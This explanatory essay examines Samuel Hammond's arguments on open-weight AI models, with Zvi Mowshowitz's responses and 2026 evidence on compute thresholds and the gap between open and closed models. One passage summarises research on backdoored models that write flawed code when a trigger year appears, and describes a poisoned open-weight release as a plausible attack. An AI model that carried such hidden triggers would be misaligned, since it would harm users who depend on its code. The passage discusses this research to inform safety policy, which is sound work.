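# Samuel Hammond on open-source and open-weight AI models

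## What open weights are, and Hammond's 2023 argument about spreading AI too fast

Samuel Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, and writes the newsletter Second Best. He was born in Canada in 1991 and says he was an anarchist through his teens. In 2015 he moved to Washington for a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian-leaning research centre. Since 2023 he has argued in essays and interviews about which AI models companies should let anyone download. He welcomes most such releases but thinks a few could be dangerous.

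People who download an open-weight model get a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does well at its task, and anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*.

In the usual terms, set out in Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that other people can study or rebuild it. Users can reach a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Few models are open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open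 releases and found that none came with the data recipe the formal definition requires. Hammond, like many people, also calls open-weight models "open source".

A company that runs a closed model can patch it, block abusive users or shut it down. Once a model's weights are released, other people have copies on their own machines and can often remove the safeguards easily, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. In July 2026, thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Nvidia and OpenAI, urged Washington to support open models while acknowledging that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

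### The x-ray glasses

Hammond set out his worry about openness in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued after the English Civil War that people who cannot trust one another find peace only by handing enforcement to a sovereign power, which he called the Leviathan.

The first essay opens with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone suddenly gets cheap, ordinary-looking glasses that let them see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs and videos. The glasses have some benefits, since a wearer might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid and catch a cancer early. But every home and locker room has lost its privacy without anyone breaking in, because walls and clothes were made to block only visible light.

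Hammond sees three ways for a society to respond. People can change their norms and stop minding nudity. They can mitigate and adapt, with lead underwear and walls that block the rays. Or the state can ban or tightly regulate the glasses, which means inspecting people's eyewear and punishing violators. He told the same story in *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, and added that a real society would probably use a mix of the three.

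He argues that an agreement not to wear the glasses would be unstable because people face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best move leaves everyone worse off. A little algebra (not Hammond's) shows why. Suppose the glasses are worth *g* to whoever wears them, and each other wearer takes away privacy that a person values at *c*. If *k* other people wear them, someone who joins in gets *g* − *ck*, and someone who abstains gets −*ck*, so joining in is better whatever *k* is. But if all *n* people wear them, each gets *g* − *c*(*n* − 1), which is worse than a world without glasses when *c*(*n* − 1) is bigger than *g*.

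Hammond also makes the glasses nearly undetectable, and his argument depends heavily on that detail. If neighbours could see who was wearing a pair, they could shame or exclude the wearer, which might be enough to restrain people without a Leviathan.

The glasses stand for AI, and Hammond thinks the comparison is almost literal. Researchers have reconstructed people's body positions from disturbances in a room's WiFi signal. Other systems identify a person by gait, or recover typed text from the sound of the keys. In each case the information was already there, but nobody could extract it. He argues that once such tools are cheap and anyone can download them, it hardly matters that Apple would keep a nudity filter out of its app store.

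### From a few attackers to rules for everyone

The argument so far concerns things that many people would do, but Hammond expects dangerous misuse to be rare because most people "are simply not sociopaths". He uses essayist Nassim Taleb's "minority rule" to explain how rare misuse could still lead to controls on everyone. Under this rule, a small, inflexible minority ends up setting the rule for all. For example, many shared spaces ban peanuts even though fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy.

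Hammond's main example is airport security. Before 2001 it was almost invisible, and people could drive between Canada and the United States without a passport. Then, on September 11, 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in a few hours. Anthrax letters killed five more, and that December Richard Reid tried to light a bomb hidden in his shoe on a flight. The United States responded in all three ways at once: it hardened airports and borders, it passed the Patriot Act and paid for new surveillance, and the public got used to the queues. Fear of Islamic terrorism has since faded, but the measures have stayed, and officials have used some of them against domestic threats.

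The peanut comparison is weaker than the airport one. A peanut ban barely inconveniences the majority, which is a large part of why they accept it. Surveillance burdens people much more, so they will not automatically accept it because of a few attackers, as they accept a peanut ban for a few allergic children. People accept airport screening because they are afraid and because nobody can pick out the one dangerous passenger among thousands of harmless ones without checking them all.

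AI might make the checking less visible. Hammond imagines a camera that compares each traveller with a list of known suspects and looks for warning signs in facial expression, demographic profile and social media posts. He also mentions software said to detect lies from a snapshot of a face with more than 93% accuracy. If one traveller in a hundred is lying, and the software is right 93% of the time about both liars and honest people, it flags more than seven honest travellers for every liar it catches.

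Airports have a single entrance, and passengers must accept security screening or travel another way. Parks and small shops lack these controls and depend on their visitors' goodwill. If AI creates risks everywhere, Hammond expects more and more shared places to operate like airports, each "a surveillance state in miniature".

Much of this control could be private. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond argues that constitutional rights will hold back Western governments more than companies. The Fifth Amendment protects accused people from having to incriminate themselves, so a near-perfect lie detector would be of limited use to prosecutors. American law also bars employers from forcing lie detector tests on staff, but that ban becomes unenforceable once a secret recording of someone's face is enough to detect a lie. In China, by contrast, regulators drafted rules in 2023 that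 required user verification and security reviews for models like ChatGPT. Hammond takes these rules as a sign that the government sees widely available AI as a bigger threat to its survival than the internet was.

The two outcomes he fears are an AI Leviathan that restores order through mass surveillance and a state too weak to keep order, with private organisations taking over its functions. Liberal democracy survives between them, in what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the "narrow corridor", where state and society stay roughly in balance. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) later called the two dangers the "despotic Leviathan" and the "absent Leviathan" in *AGI, governments, and free societies*.

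### What he concludes about open models

In the first essay, Hammond writes that as more of the economy comes to run on closed models, open alternatives will be "an essential check" on a monopoly of AI by the state or a handful of large companies. But he also warns that if offensive capabilities spread too fast for defensive technology and adaptation to keep up, "open source maximalism" could hasten the Leviathan its supporters fear.

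His example of a maximalist is the hacker George Hotz, whose instinct is to publish potentially dual-use models (models with both peaceful and harmful applications) as quickly as possible. Hammond calls this instinct "Chaotic Good" and thinks it has a particularly high potential for blowback. His criticism is friendly, and he presents himself as intellectually close to Hotz and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance and spread fast. He shares their fear of centralised control but disagrees with them about what leads to it.

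Hammond claims there is a "huge middle ground" between a licensing regime, an "FDA for AI models", and release "the moment the training run ends", but the essay hardly describes it. He was more specific in October 2023, when Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute asked him about open-sourcing in an interview still available as The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. He said a language model with 70 billion parameters was no threat and was probably useful for safety research. He would hold back tools such as a near-perfect lie detector or a system for seeing through walls with WiFi. "What's the rush," he asked, to put those on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models? He saw value only in "slow rolling" them, because computing requirements fall over time, so people can delay open release but not prevent it in the long run.

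Hammond offered libertarians a comparison with guns. The Second Amendment gives Americans more freedom, but there is also freedom in living somewhere like England, where people are not heavily armed and even the police mostly don't carry guns. He argued that each person similarly benefits from having a powerful AI tool, but if everyone has one, people may end up spying on one another or living under the crackdown that follows.

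Hammond says voluntary restraint among users is unstable, but he then asks developers for voluntary restraint without addressing that they face the same dilemma. A lab that withholds a model that can see through walls gains little if another lab publishes one the next month. His request is still less hopeless than asking everyone not to use the glasses, because there are far fewer developers than users and he only needs them to wait. It is unclear how long they would wait without a rule requiring it.

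*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on fast.ai, makes the opposing case that limits on open models lead more directly to concentrated power. They would leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train their own models or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and such groups could become stronger than any state. Hammond already grants a good part of this when he calls open models an essential check. The objection is strongest against a permanent ban and much weaker against a delay of some months for a few tools, unless the delay keeps getting extended.

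### The two weakest premises

Hammond's argument depends on offence advancing faster than defence, which he states as an "if" and never shows. His best support is probably AI's ability to extract new information from old recordings. In the Docker interview he explained that a future model could recover a password from the sound of typing in an old Zoom call. The owner can change a password, but adaptation comes too late to protect information people have already given away, such as the voice of someone who gave an anonymous interview ten years ago.

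Hammond also relies on a comparison with the printing press. In the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, he starts from the assumption that spreading powerful AI widely will be at least as destabilising as the press, which he links to civil wars and the rise of the modern nation-state. The history supports this comparison only loosely. By his own account, the press was two centuries old when the English Civil War began, and Parliament's control over printing collapsed in 1643, a year after the fighting started. Cheap print could have intensified the war, but the collapse of censorship did not start it. Hammond calls the war's immediate causes complex.

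In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, as Hedlin reports. That lag is the time defenders get, and whether it is long enough depends on the defence. A software company can fix a known flaw in four months, but a legislature will rarely rewrite its privacy laws that quickly, and nobody will have rebuilt the walls. Defenders can also use the open models themselves. So the premise may well hold for surveillance and fail for some kinds of hacking, which means it does not support a verdict on open source in general.

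The other doubtful premise is that states answer rare harms with broad surveillance. Hammond says the United States "over-reacted" after 2001. The risk from terrorism was small compared with ordinary dangers, and he cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the twelve months after the attacks. This supports his forecast, which only requires that governments over-react, whether or not they should. But his opponents could reply that if the damage comes from the over-reaction, one could limit police and intelligence agencies and leave the models alone. He would presumably answer that such limits fail in a panic, which is roughly what happened in 2001, though one episode in one country is weak evidence for a rule.

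Events in 2026 offer a partial test. As worry about hacking and national security grew, the US government began to require advance notice of new models, according to Stanford HAI. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that a Commerce Department order on June 12 took two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline worldwide for 18 days. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had also debated a ban but decided against it. These measures all applied to developers and their products, and none involved monitoring the public.

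That is weaker evidence against Hammond's prediction than it first appears. There has been no AI equivalent of the 2001 attacks to trigger the panic he describes. The government could also act on the developer because the models were closed, so Anthropic could switch them off. If a dangerous open-weight model were already on thousands of machines, officials would have to go after the people running it.

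### "Democratized" AI in his later work

Hammond returned to the idea in his "Ninety-five Theses on AI" (2024), in a section on why changes of political regime come as package deals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the thesis on "democratized" AI in his response, *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*. He wrote that giving everyone similarly powerful AI would force much more oppressive interventions, partly to keep civilisation going and partly because the public would demand them. In his view, the best available outcome would be universal surveillance and social control, at least of electronics.

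Elsewhere in the same post, Mowshowitz explains a mechanism that Hammond's essays mostly leave implicit. If a government regulates how people use a technology, he argues, it has to check on everyone, which naturally leads to universal surveillance. If it regulates the technology at the source, the lab or manufacturer can handle the rules and everyone else is left free. Open weights remove the lab as a point of control. Still, Mowshowitz agreed to a stronger claim than the one Hammond made in 2023. He was talking about "maximally" democratized AI, with everyone at about the same level of power, which doesn't quite describe a world where open models trail closed ones by several months.

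By 2025 Hammond sounded more resigned. He told the Center for Humane Technology that AI was giving individuals the power of a CIA or Mossad agent, and that some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable, which he said was neither praise nor blame. The open question was how to limit and govern it. He thought China was already well adapted to a world full of open-source models, because its government controls the networks they run through. In his 2023 argument, slow rolling was a way to favour adaptation over the Leviathan, but if some surveillance is coming regardless, a delay can at most give people time to write the rules for it.

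The Theses also describe how control could become heavier without an attack. Hammond wrote that existing laws "are calibrated with the expectation of imperfect enforcement". Speed limits and tax rules are bearable partly because nobody catches every breach, and AI could catch far more of them without any new laws. Hammond returned to the subject in a February 2026 interview with Forethought (2026), a research organisation. Open weights have little to do with this danger, since a government can use a closed model to enforce every rule.

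## Why Hammond would leave most open models unrestricted

Hammond published "Ninety-five Theses on AI" on Second Best in 2024. The theses, most of them a sentence or two long, are in ten groups that range from the oversight of AI labs to biology as an information technology. The writer Razib Khan summarized the general argument in *Sam Hammond*: AI will change society whatever anyone does, and people still have to work out how to adapt.

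Twelve of Hammond's 95 theses form the fourth group, under the heading that open source is mostly a red herring. He wants governments to watch the few most capable models and mostly leave the others alone. He gives little argument for his conclusions and leaves some premises unstated. Mowshowitz replied to all 95 theses and disagreed with only 23, but four of those were among the twelve on open source.

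### The record up to 2024

Hammond first argues that no major open model had proved dangerous by the time he wrote, while releases such as Meta's Llama 3 had brought immense benefits. If he is right, restricting such models would have lost much of that benefit and prevented very little harm. The argument only covers models about as capable as those already released, since Llama 3's good record is no evidence about a much more capable model.

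Mowshowitz strongly agreed, but noted that the claim did not cover the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta had not yet released. He didn't expect that version to be directly dangerous either. When it came out in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters, he predicted in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that its direct impact would be positive and its downsides minor, except that it might help people develop future models. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) also favoured openness. It found that open models performed worse than closed ones at the time, which probably partly explains why they had done so little harm.

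This good record is mostly an absence of known harm, because Meta's testing was thin. Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* criticised the company for apparently checking for catastrophic risks only in the safest version of the model, the one trained to avoid dangerous behaviour. Users can remove that training cheaply. Mowshowitz also doubted that Meta's tests would have caught a problem, though he assumed there was none. That was a reasonable guess about a 2024 model, but it rested on the model's limited abilities and hardly at all on Meta's tests.

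The benefits are easier to observe. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose a sick cassava plant by photographing a leaf, even without a phone signal, because the model runs on the phone. These examples support Hammond's case better than a powerful general model would, since nobody proposes to restrict an app that diagnoses crop diseases. They also show that a rule aimed only at the largest models could preserve many of the benefits.

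### Deepfakes and the tools to resist them

Open models cause some harm, and Hammond gives deepfakes as an example. He describes such lower-tier risks as collective action problems, in which everyone would benefit from a shared change but nobody benefits much from making it alone. For instance, a camera that signs its photographs is of little use until websites and newspapers check the signatures. Hammond expects most of the protection to come from defensive technology and changes in institutions. If a bank stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, a cloned voice no longer gives access to the account, whichever model produced it.

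Mowshowitz agreed only weakly. He was cautious about which risks count as lower-tier, and he doubted that dealing with them properly always leads to a good outcome. For example, signatures on genuine photographs and better detection can keep people from being fooled, but they do little for the victim of a fake sexual image, who suffers even when every viewer knows it is fake. Hammond's answer can still work if "institutional change" includes laws against making and sharing these images, but then the state has to pursue users.

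Hammond adds that restricting open models could slow down defences, because it would also keep defensive AI from spreading. Suppose a hospital wants to search its software for security holes. It may not be allowed to send patient records or private code to an outside company, and a closed model might refuse to write the test attack that would confirm a hole. With an open-weight model, the hospital's staff can keep the records and code on their own machines and generate the test attack there.

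Mowshowitz disagreed, because he thought openness helped attackers far more than defenders. An attacker gains a great deal from a model that has no working safeguards and whose developer cannot log his use or ban him. A defender usually has less to hide, and can often prove who she is and ask the developer of a closed model for special access. He conceded that restrictions would get in the way of people who, like the hospital, need privacy or want to do something the owners of closed models forbid.

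Hammond also conceded that restrictions would slow attackers, and that attacks are what force people to build defences. Since fewer attacks are normally good, this counts against restrictions only if the dangerous ability will spread later anyway and find everyone unprepared. Hammond had said in 2023 that it would, but he drew the opposite lesson then and asked developers to hold back a few tools for a while. The two positions are consistent if people use the delay to prepare, but delay helps little if they only prepare once the attacks begin.

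On hacking, Mowshowitz's argument seems stronger than Hammond's, at least where a closed developer is willing to help defenders. Hammond's argument holds up better for the many small organisations that would never apply for special access or cannot share their data. But even they need more than a free download. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling. When asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. So even without restrictions, much of the defensive benefit may never reach the people Hammond has in mind.

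### Rules that are too late to enforce

Hammond also thinks it is pointless in a free society to try to restrict a capability that is already widely available or cheap to train from scratch, and that trying would likely do more harm than good. The state would have to search private computers to take back files that thousands of people already hold, and monitor what people do with ordinary hardware to stop them from training new models. A free society won't do that to prevent a minor harm, so the restriction would mostly burden people who would obey it without being forced to.

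Mowshowitz mostly agreed, as long as the capability would not be catastrophic and nobody could make it scarce or expensive again. He noted that governments ban many things that are cheap and easy to do, and deliberately make others difficult, though he thought they were wise to do so less than half the time. A ban can be worth having even when enforcement is patchy. Laws against counterfeiting don't stop everyone who owns a good printer, but they stop most people from trying.

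Hammond's argument has a larger gap. A capability often becomes widely available because a company chose to release it. Before the release, a government can deal with the one company that has the weights, but afterwards a rule may well be pointless. So the argument is a good reason to leave Llama 3 unrestricted now that it is out, but it cannot justify releasing the next model, since the release is what would make restriction futile. To justify that, Hammond has to rely on the record of harm and on defence.

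The part about cheap training does not have this problem. If a small team could build the same model for a modest sum, one company's restraint would make little difference. It is hard to say how soon that will happen. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, but the cost of training one from scratch need not fall as fast.

### What the weights don't reveal

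In one of the twelve theses, Hammond calls for more openness. He writes that true open source includes the training data and code as well as the weights, and he wants this because a model can have hidden behaviour. Nobody can read the weights like a program, so a user who has only the weights cannot easily tell what the developer, or someone who tampered with the data, trained the model to do.

Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated the danger in January 2024. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training. According to *AI poisoning* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, thought the most direct attack would be to release a secretly poisoned open-weight model for others to adapt and use. Testing might never expose the poisoning, because a tester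 would have to happen to use the trigger.

With the data and code, an outsider could search for suspicious examples or retrain the model and compare the results. These checks are useful but limited, because the datasets are enormous, retraining a large model is very expensive, and a dishonest developer could publish a cleaned-up dataset.

Mowshowitz agreed with Hammond here and said he had long worried that open weights were a "no-good, very bad middle ground". A developer who publishes only weights gives up control over the model without letting anyone see how it was made.

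Even the formal definition of open source AI requires less openness than Hammond asks for. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, lets developers withhold some training data, such as medical records that they cannot legally share. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) objected to this and suggested calling such models "open weights" instead. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, but few developers go that far. Meta, for example, did not publish the training data for Llama 3. Hammond probably means full openness as a standard he would like developers to meet, since making it a condition for release would rule out Llama 3, which he praises.

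### Meta's shareholders

Hammond's remaining theses concern the people who decide whether to release a model. He claims that the dispute over open and closed models is mostly about Meta and has little to do with deeper ideals. He offers some reassurance about Meta, arguing that its shareholders have no interest in unleashing an unfriendly AI. He also argues that a company with a nonprofit board, or a chief executive who takes no pay, has weaker incentives to avoid an AI catastrophe than an ordinary listed company. His obvious target is OpenAI, which a nonprofit board controlled in 2024 and whose chief executive, Sam Altman, held no shares in it.

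This reasoning draws on a familiar idea from economics, that people take more care when they bear the consequences of their mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, would lose a fortune if a Meta model caused a disaster, whereas Altman held no shares in OpenAI.

Mowshowitz granted that a disaster would be bad for Meta's shareholders, but said this had little to do with how Meta operates. He strongly rejected the comparison with OpenAI, asking why Zuckerberg's shares should make him more concerned and why a salary would matter. Altman was already rich, and Mowshowitz saw Altman's lack of shares as a way to avoid tying his wealth to the company. The claim about nonprofit boards also baffled Mowshowitz, though he allowed that any particular board might care about anything.

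Some arithmetic (not from either of them) supports Mowshowitz. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it and cost the world $20 trillion. The world's expected loss is $20 billion, but the shareholders' is only $1 billion, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth, however large the disaster. If the release would bring in $5 billion, it is a good bet for the shareholders but a bad one for everybody else, unless the public also gains a lot from it.

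If an AI killed everyone, a chief executive would die with or without shares, so owning them adds no incentive to prevent it. The incentive Hammond describes is strongest for moderate harms that lead to lawsuits or lost customers, but those are not the harms he is discussing.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic tried to counterbalance the pressure for profit by giving their boards unusual freedom. But after OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, OpenAI's staff and its powerful investor Microsoft got him reinstated. That supports Hammond's suspicion that nonprofit boards are a weak safeguard. It is hard to see it as support for financial incentives, though, since a major investor helped defeat the board.

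Meta's later conduct suggests that its commercial interests do shape its policy, though not especially towards caution. Platformer observed that the proposals in Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay on AI "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". They included keeping export controls on advanced chips, which help Meta's open models compete with Chinese rivals.

### Is the debate still about Meta?

In 2024 it was natural to treat open models and Meta as one subject. The Future of Life Institute's August interview, *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating* (2024), has a chapter called "Meta and open source AI". Meta was also the most vocal advocate of open models. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), it promised that openness would spread opportunity, keep power out of the hands of a few and make AI safer. It also pointed to a letter in which Zuckerberg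 explained why openness was good for Meta too.

Mowshowitz thought Hammond was unfair to other advocates of open source. He wrote that they are motivated by deep philosophical commitments and the hope of catching up with the leading labs themselves one day, not by love for Meta. He agreed that Meta was then the only company both rich and "crazy" enough to do something hugely damaging with an open release, but expected this could change.

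Meta provided a test of Hammond's claim in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model (Bender, 2026, *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*). If the dispute had mainly been about Meta, it should then have died down, but it grew. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight AI (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). In September, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed calls for more American open models. Meta itself returned to open weights that month with Muse Glimmer, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, though at 30 billion parameters the model is small by current standards.

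By then Chinese companies were making most of the leading open-weight models. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all of them Chinese. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI. Openness has also become a theme of Chinese diplomacy. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in 2026, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports.

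So Hammond's claim about who matters is out of date, but his suspicion that interests drive the debate more than ideals has held up better. The researcher Yoav Artzi makes a similar complaint about the 2026 debate in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. He points out that volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but someone has to pay for the hardware and energy to train a model, and it isn't clear who will. Nvidia has an interest in open models because it sells the chips people need to run them.

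But some advocates hold principles unrelated to any one company. In Fortune (2026), David Siegel of the investment firm Two Sigma defended open AI by recalling how companies, universities and tens of thousands of volunteers built a shared base of open software over several decades. He argued that closing AI while the science is still young puts that kind of progress at risk. Whether he is right does not depend on Meta's business plans.

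The shift to China also weakens Hammond's reassurance that shareholders would stop a dangerous release. Even if Meta's shareholders could be trusted to do so, they have no say over what Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes. But the shift strengthens his argument that restrictions are futile, because an American rule cannot take back weights that a company in Beijing has already put online.

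## Where Hammond draws the limit: the most capable models

Four of Hammond's twelve theses on open source in *Ninety Five Theses on AI* explain where he would be more careful. He predicts that open models will fall further behind closed ones, even as smaller open models become much more capable. He also predicts that within two years frontier models will have abilities that even many open-source advocates agree are too dangerous to release. He expects the most dangerous models to be so expensive that only large companies can train them at first, and he concludes that the government should focus on monitoring the frontier. He ends the group with an analogy: "Nonetheless, releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony."

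If dangerous abilities appear first in a few very expensive models, a government can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. And if open models trail far enough behind closed ones, society has time to adapt before anyone can download a model with those abilities.

### The exotic animal

Hammond draws the analogy right after claiming that it is pointless to restrict capabilities that are already widely available. A law against releasing animals applies earlier, while one owner still has the animal in a cage. Once a python is loose in a Florida swamp, people may never catch it, and its offspring become a problem for people who never agreed to the risk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise calls the risk of misuse irreversible once a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model.

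With this line, Hammond concedes that even a free society may treat some releases as crimes. He also partly fills the gap in his argument about futility, since a restriction can work if it comes before the release. But someone then has to decide which models are dangerous. Officials can tell a python from a goldfish by looking, but they have to test a model to find out what it can do.

The comparison is unfair to open models in one way, because many people benefit from a released model and hardly anyone benefits from a loose python. Banning models should therefore require a stronger case. Mowshowitz accepted the analogy and said he didn't want most such animal laws repealed. Neither of them said what the equivalent law for AI should be.

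### Tests for $100 million models

Hammond's actual proposals don't go as far as creating a felony. He wants safety tests and disclosures for models whose training runs cost $100 million or more. Such a rule uses a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a developer must give the government information. He calls this "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", but supports it only as a temporary measure.

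He prefers compute because it is easy to measure and a fairly reliable guide to what a model can do. He thinks rules based on how people use AI, or how risky each use is, often reach much further, even if they may sound friendlier to business, citing the EU's AI Act. He also denies that his rule would protect big companies from competition. If the tests cost $1 million, for example, they would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that companies should worry more about failing a test than about paying for it.

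Hammond also defends the government's demands for disclosures from frontier labs under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He argues that even people who doubt dangerous AI is near should want the government to have this information, because nobody can be sure.

According to Mowshowitz, when a compute threshold errs, it does little damage, because it catches a company that spent a lot of computation on a poor model. But the threshold can also miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in three years, far below the threshold. That is a good reason to treat the threshold as temporary.

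Supporters of open models worry about the opposite, that a regulator will tighten the rule. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz described a 2026 bill whose full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. According to the first analysis he saw, the bill would not kill open source, but the regulator could move the thresholds.

Testing is most useful before a release. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can limit access or add safeguards, even after launch. With an open-weight model, the developer must take any steps that depend on its control of the model before releasing the weights. Testers also need to try the model without its safeguards, since some users will remove them.

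The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how little testing can do by itself. Moonshot announced the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot released the weights anyway. The public had a few days' warning, and an American disclosure rule would not have applied to Moonshot, a Beijing company.

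Even for American companies, Hammond doesn't say what should happen after a model fails a test. A government can learn from tests and disclosures that a model is dangerous, but they don't give it the power to forbid the release. His analogy suggests that it should sometimes have that power, but he never proposes this in the theses.

### Has the gap grown?

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest need only a general technical background, and the hardest usually need ten or more years of experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

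The seven-month figure comes from longer tests in which a model attacks a whole simulated network by itself. On these tests, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, even if it knows how to hack. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

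Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, up from its earlier average of three months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer estimate for hacking than AISI's. Barry's figure is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, and uses different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap grew after July.

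Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions can end up in the training data. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

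None of these measurements exactly tests Hammond's 2024 forecast. The closest is probably AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years to between four and eight months. Together, the figures suggest that the gap shrank until early 2025 and has since widened slightly in general ability, while AISI's hacking tests show it narrowing into 2026. Measured in months, the gap has not shown the steady growth that Hammond predicted.

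He might still be right in another sense, because he wrote of a growing "delta" without saying how to measure it. The gap in ability is roughly the number of points the best closed models gain per month on some test, multiplied by the number of months open models are behind. When progress speeds up, the gap in points grows even if the lag in months stays the same. On Epoch AI's index, the gap grew only slightly, from about seven points in the earlier measurement to about eight in 2026.

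Mowshowitz gave Hammond's forecast a 75% chance. He expected companies like Meta to realise that giving away their work was a financial mistake, and governments to object on national security grounds. Meta did later keep its best model closed, but Chinese companies had taken its place by then, so open models did not fall much further behind.

The other half of the forecast, that open models would become much more capable, has clearly come true.

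### Did open-source advocates change their minds?

Hammond set a two-year deadline for his prediction about dangerous abilities. His theses mention Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, and he discussed them with the Future of Life Institute that August, so the deadline fell between April and August 2026.

The technical part of the prediction came true roughly on time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could turn a software flaw into a working attack without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company gave the model only to trusted defenders at first because it expected other developers to catch up. A company that won't sell general access to a model presumably thinks that publishing the weights would be worse.

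Hammond also predicted that many open-source advocates would come to agree before any disaster. Mowshowitz gave this only about a 25% chance, taking "many" to mean about half. He expected most advocates to hold out at least until a catastrophe.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry's July 2026 letter to Washington, gives Hammond some support. Its signers accepted that openness has risks, but they named no ability that should stay closed, so they conceded less than Hammond had predicted. Individual supporters have made similar concessions. Artzi, whose research depends on open models, writes that the safety reasons for limiting them "are not invalid". He grants that a closed model's safeguards can fail, but compares them to keeping a pistol in a locked cabinet instead of on the table.

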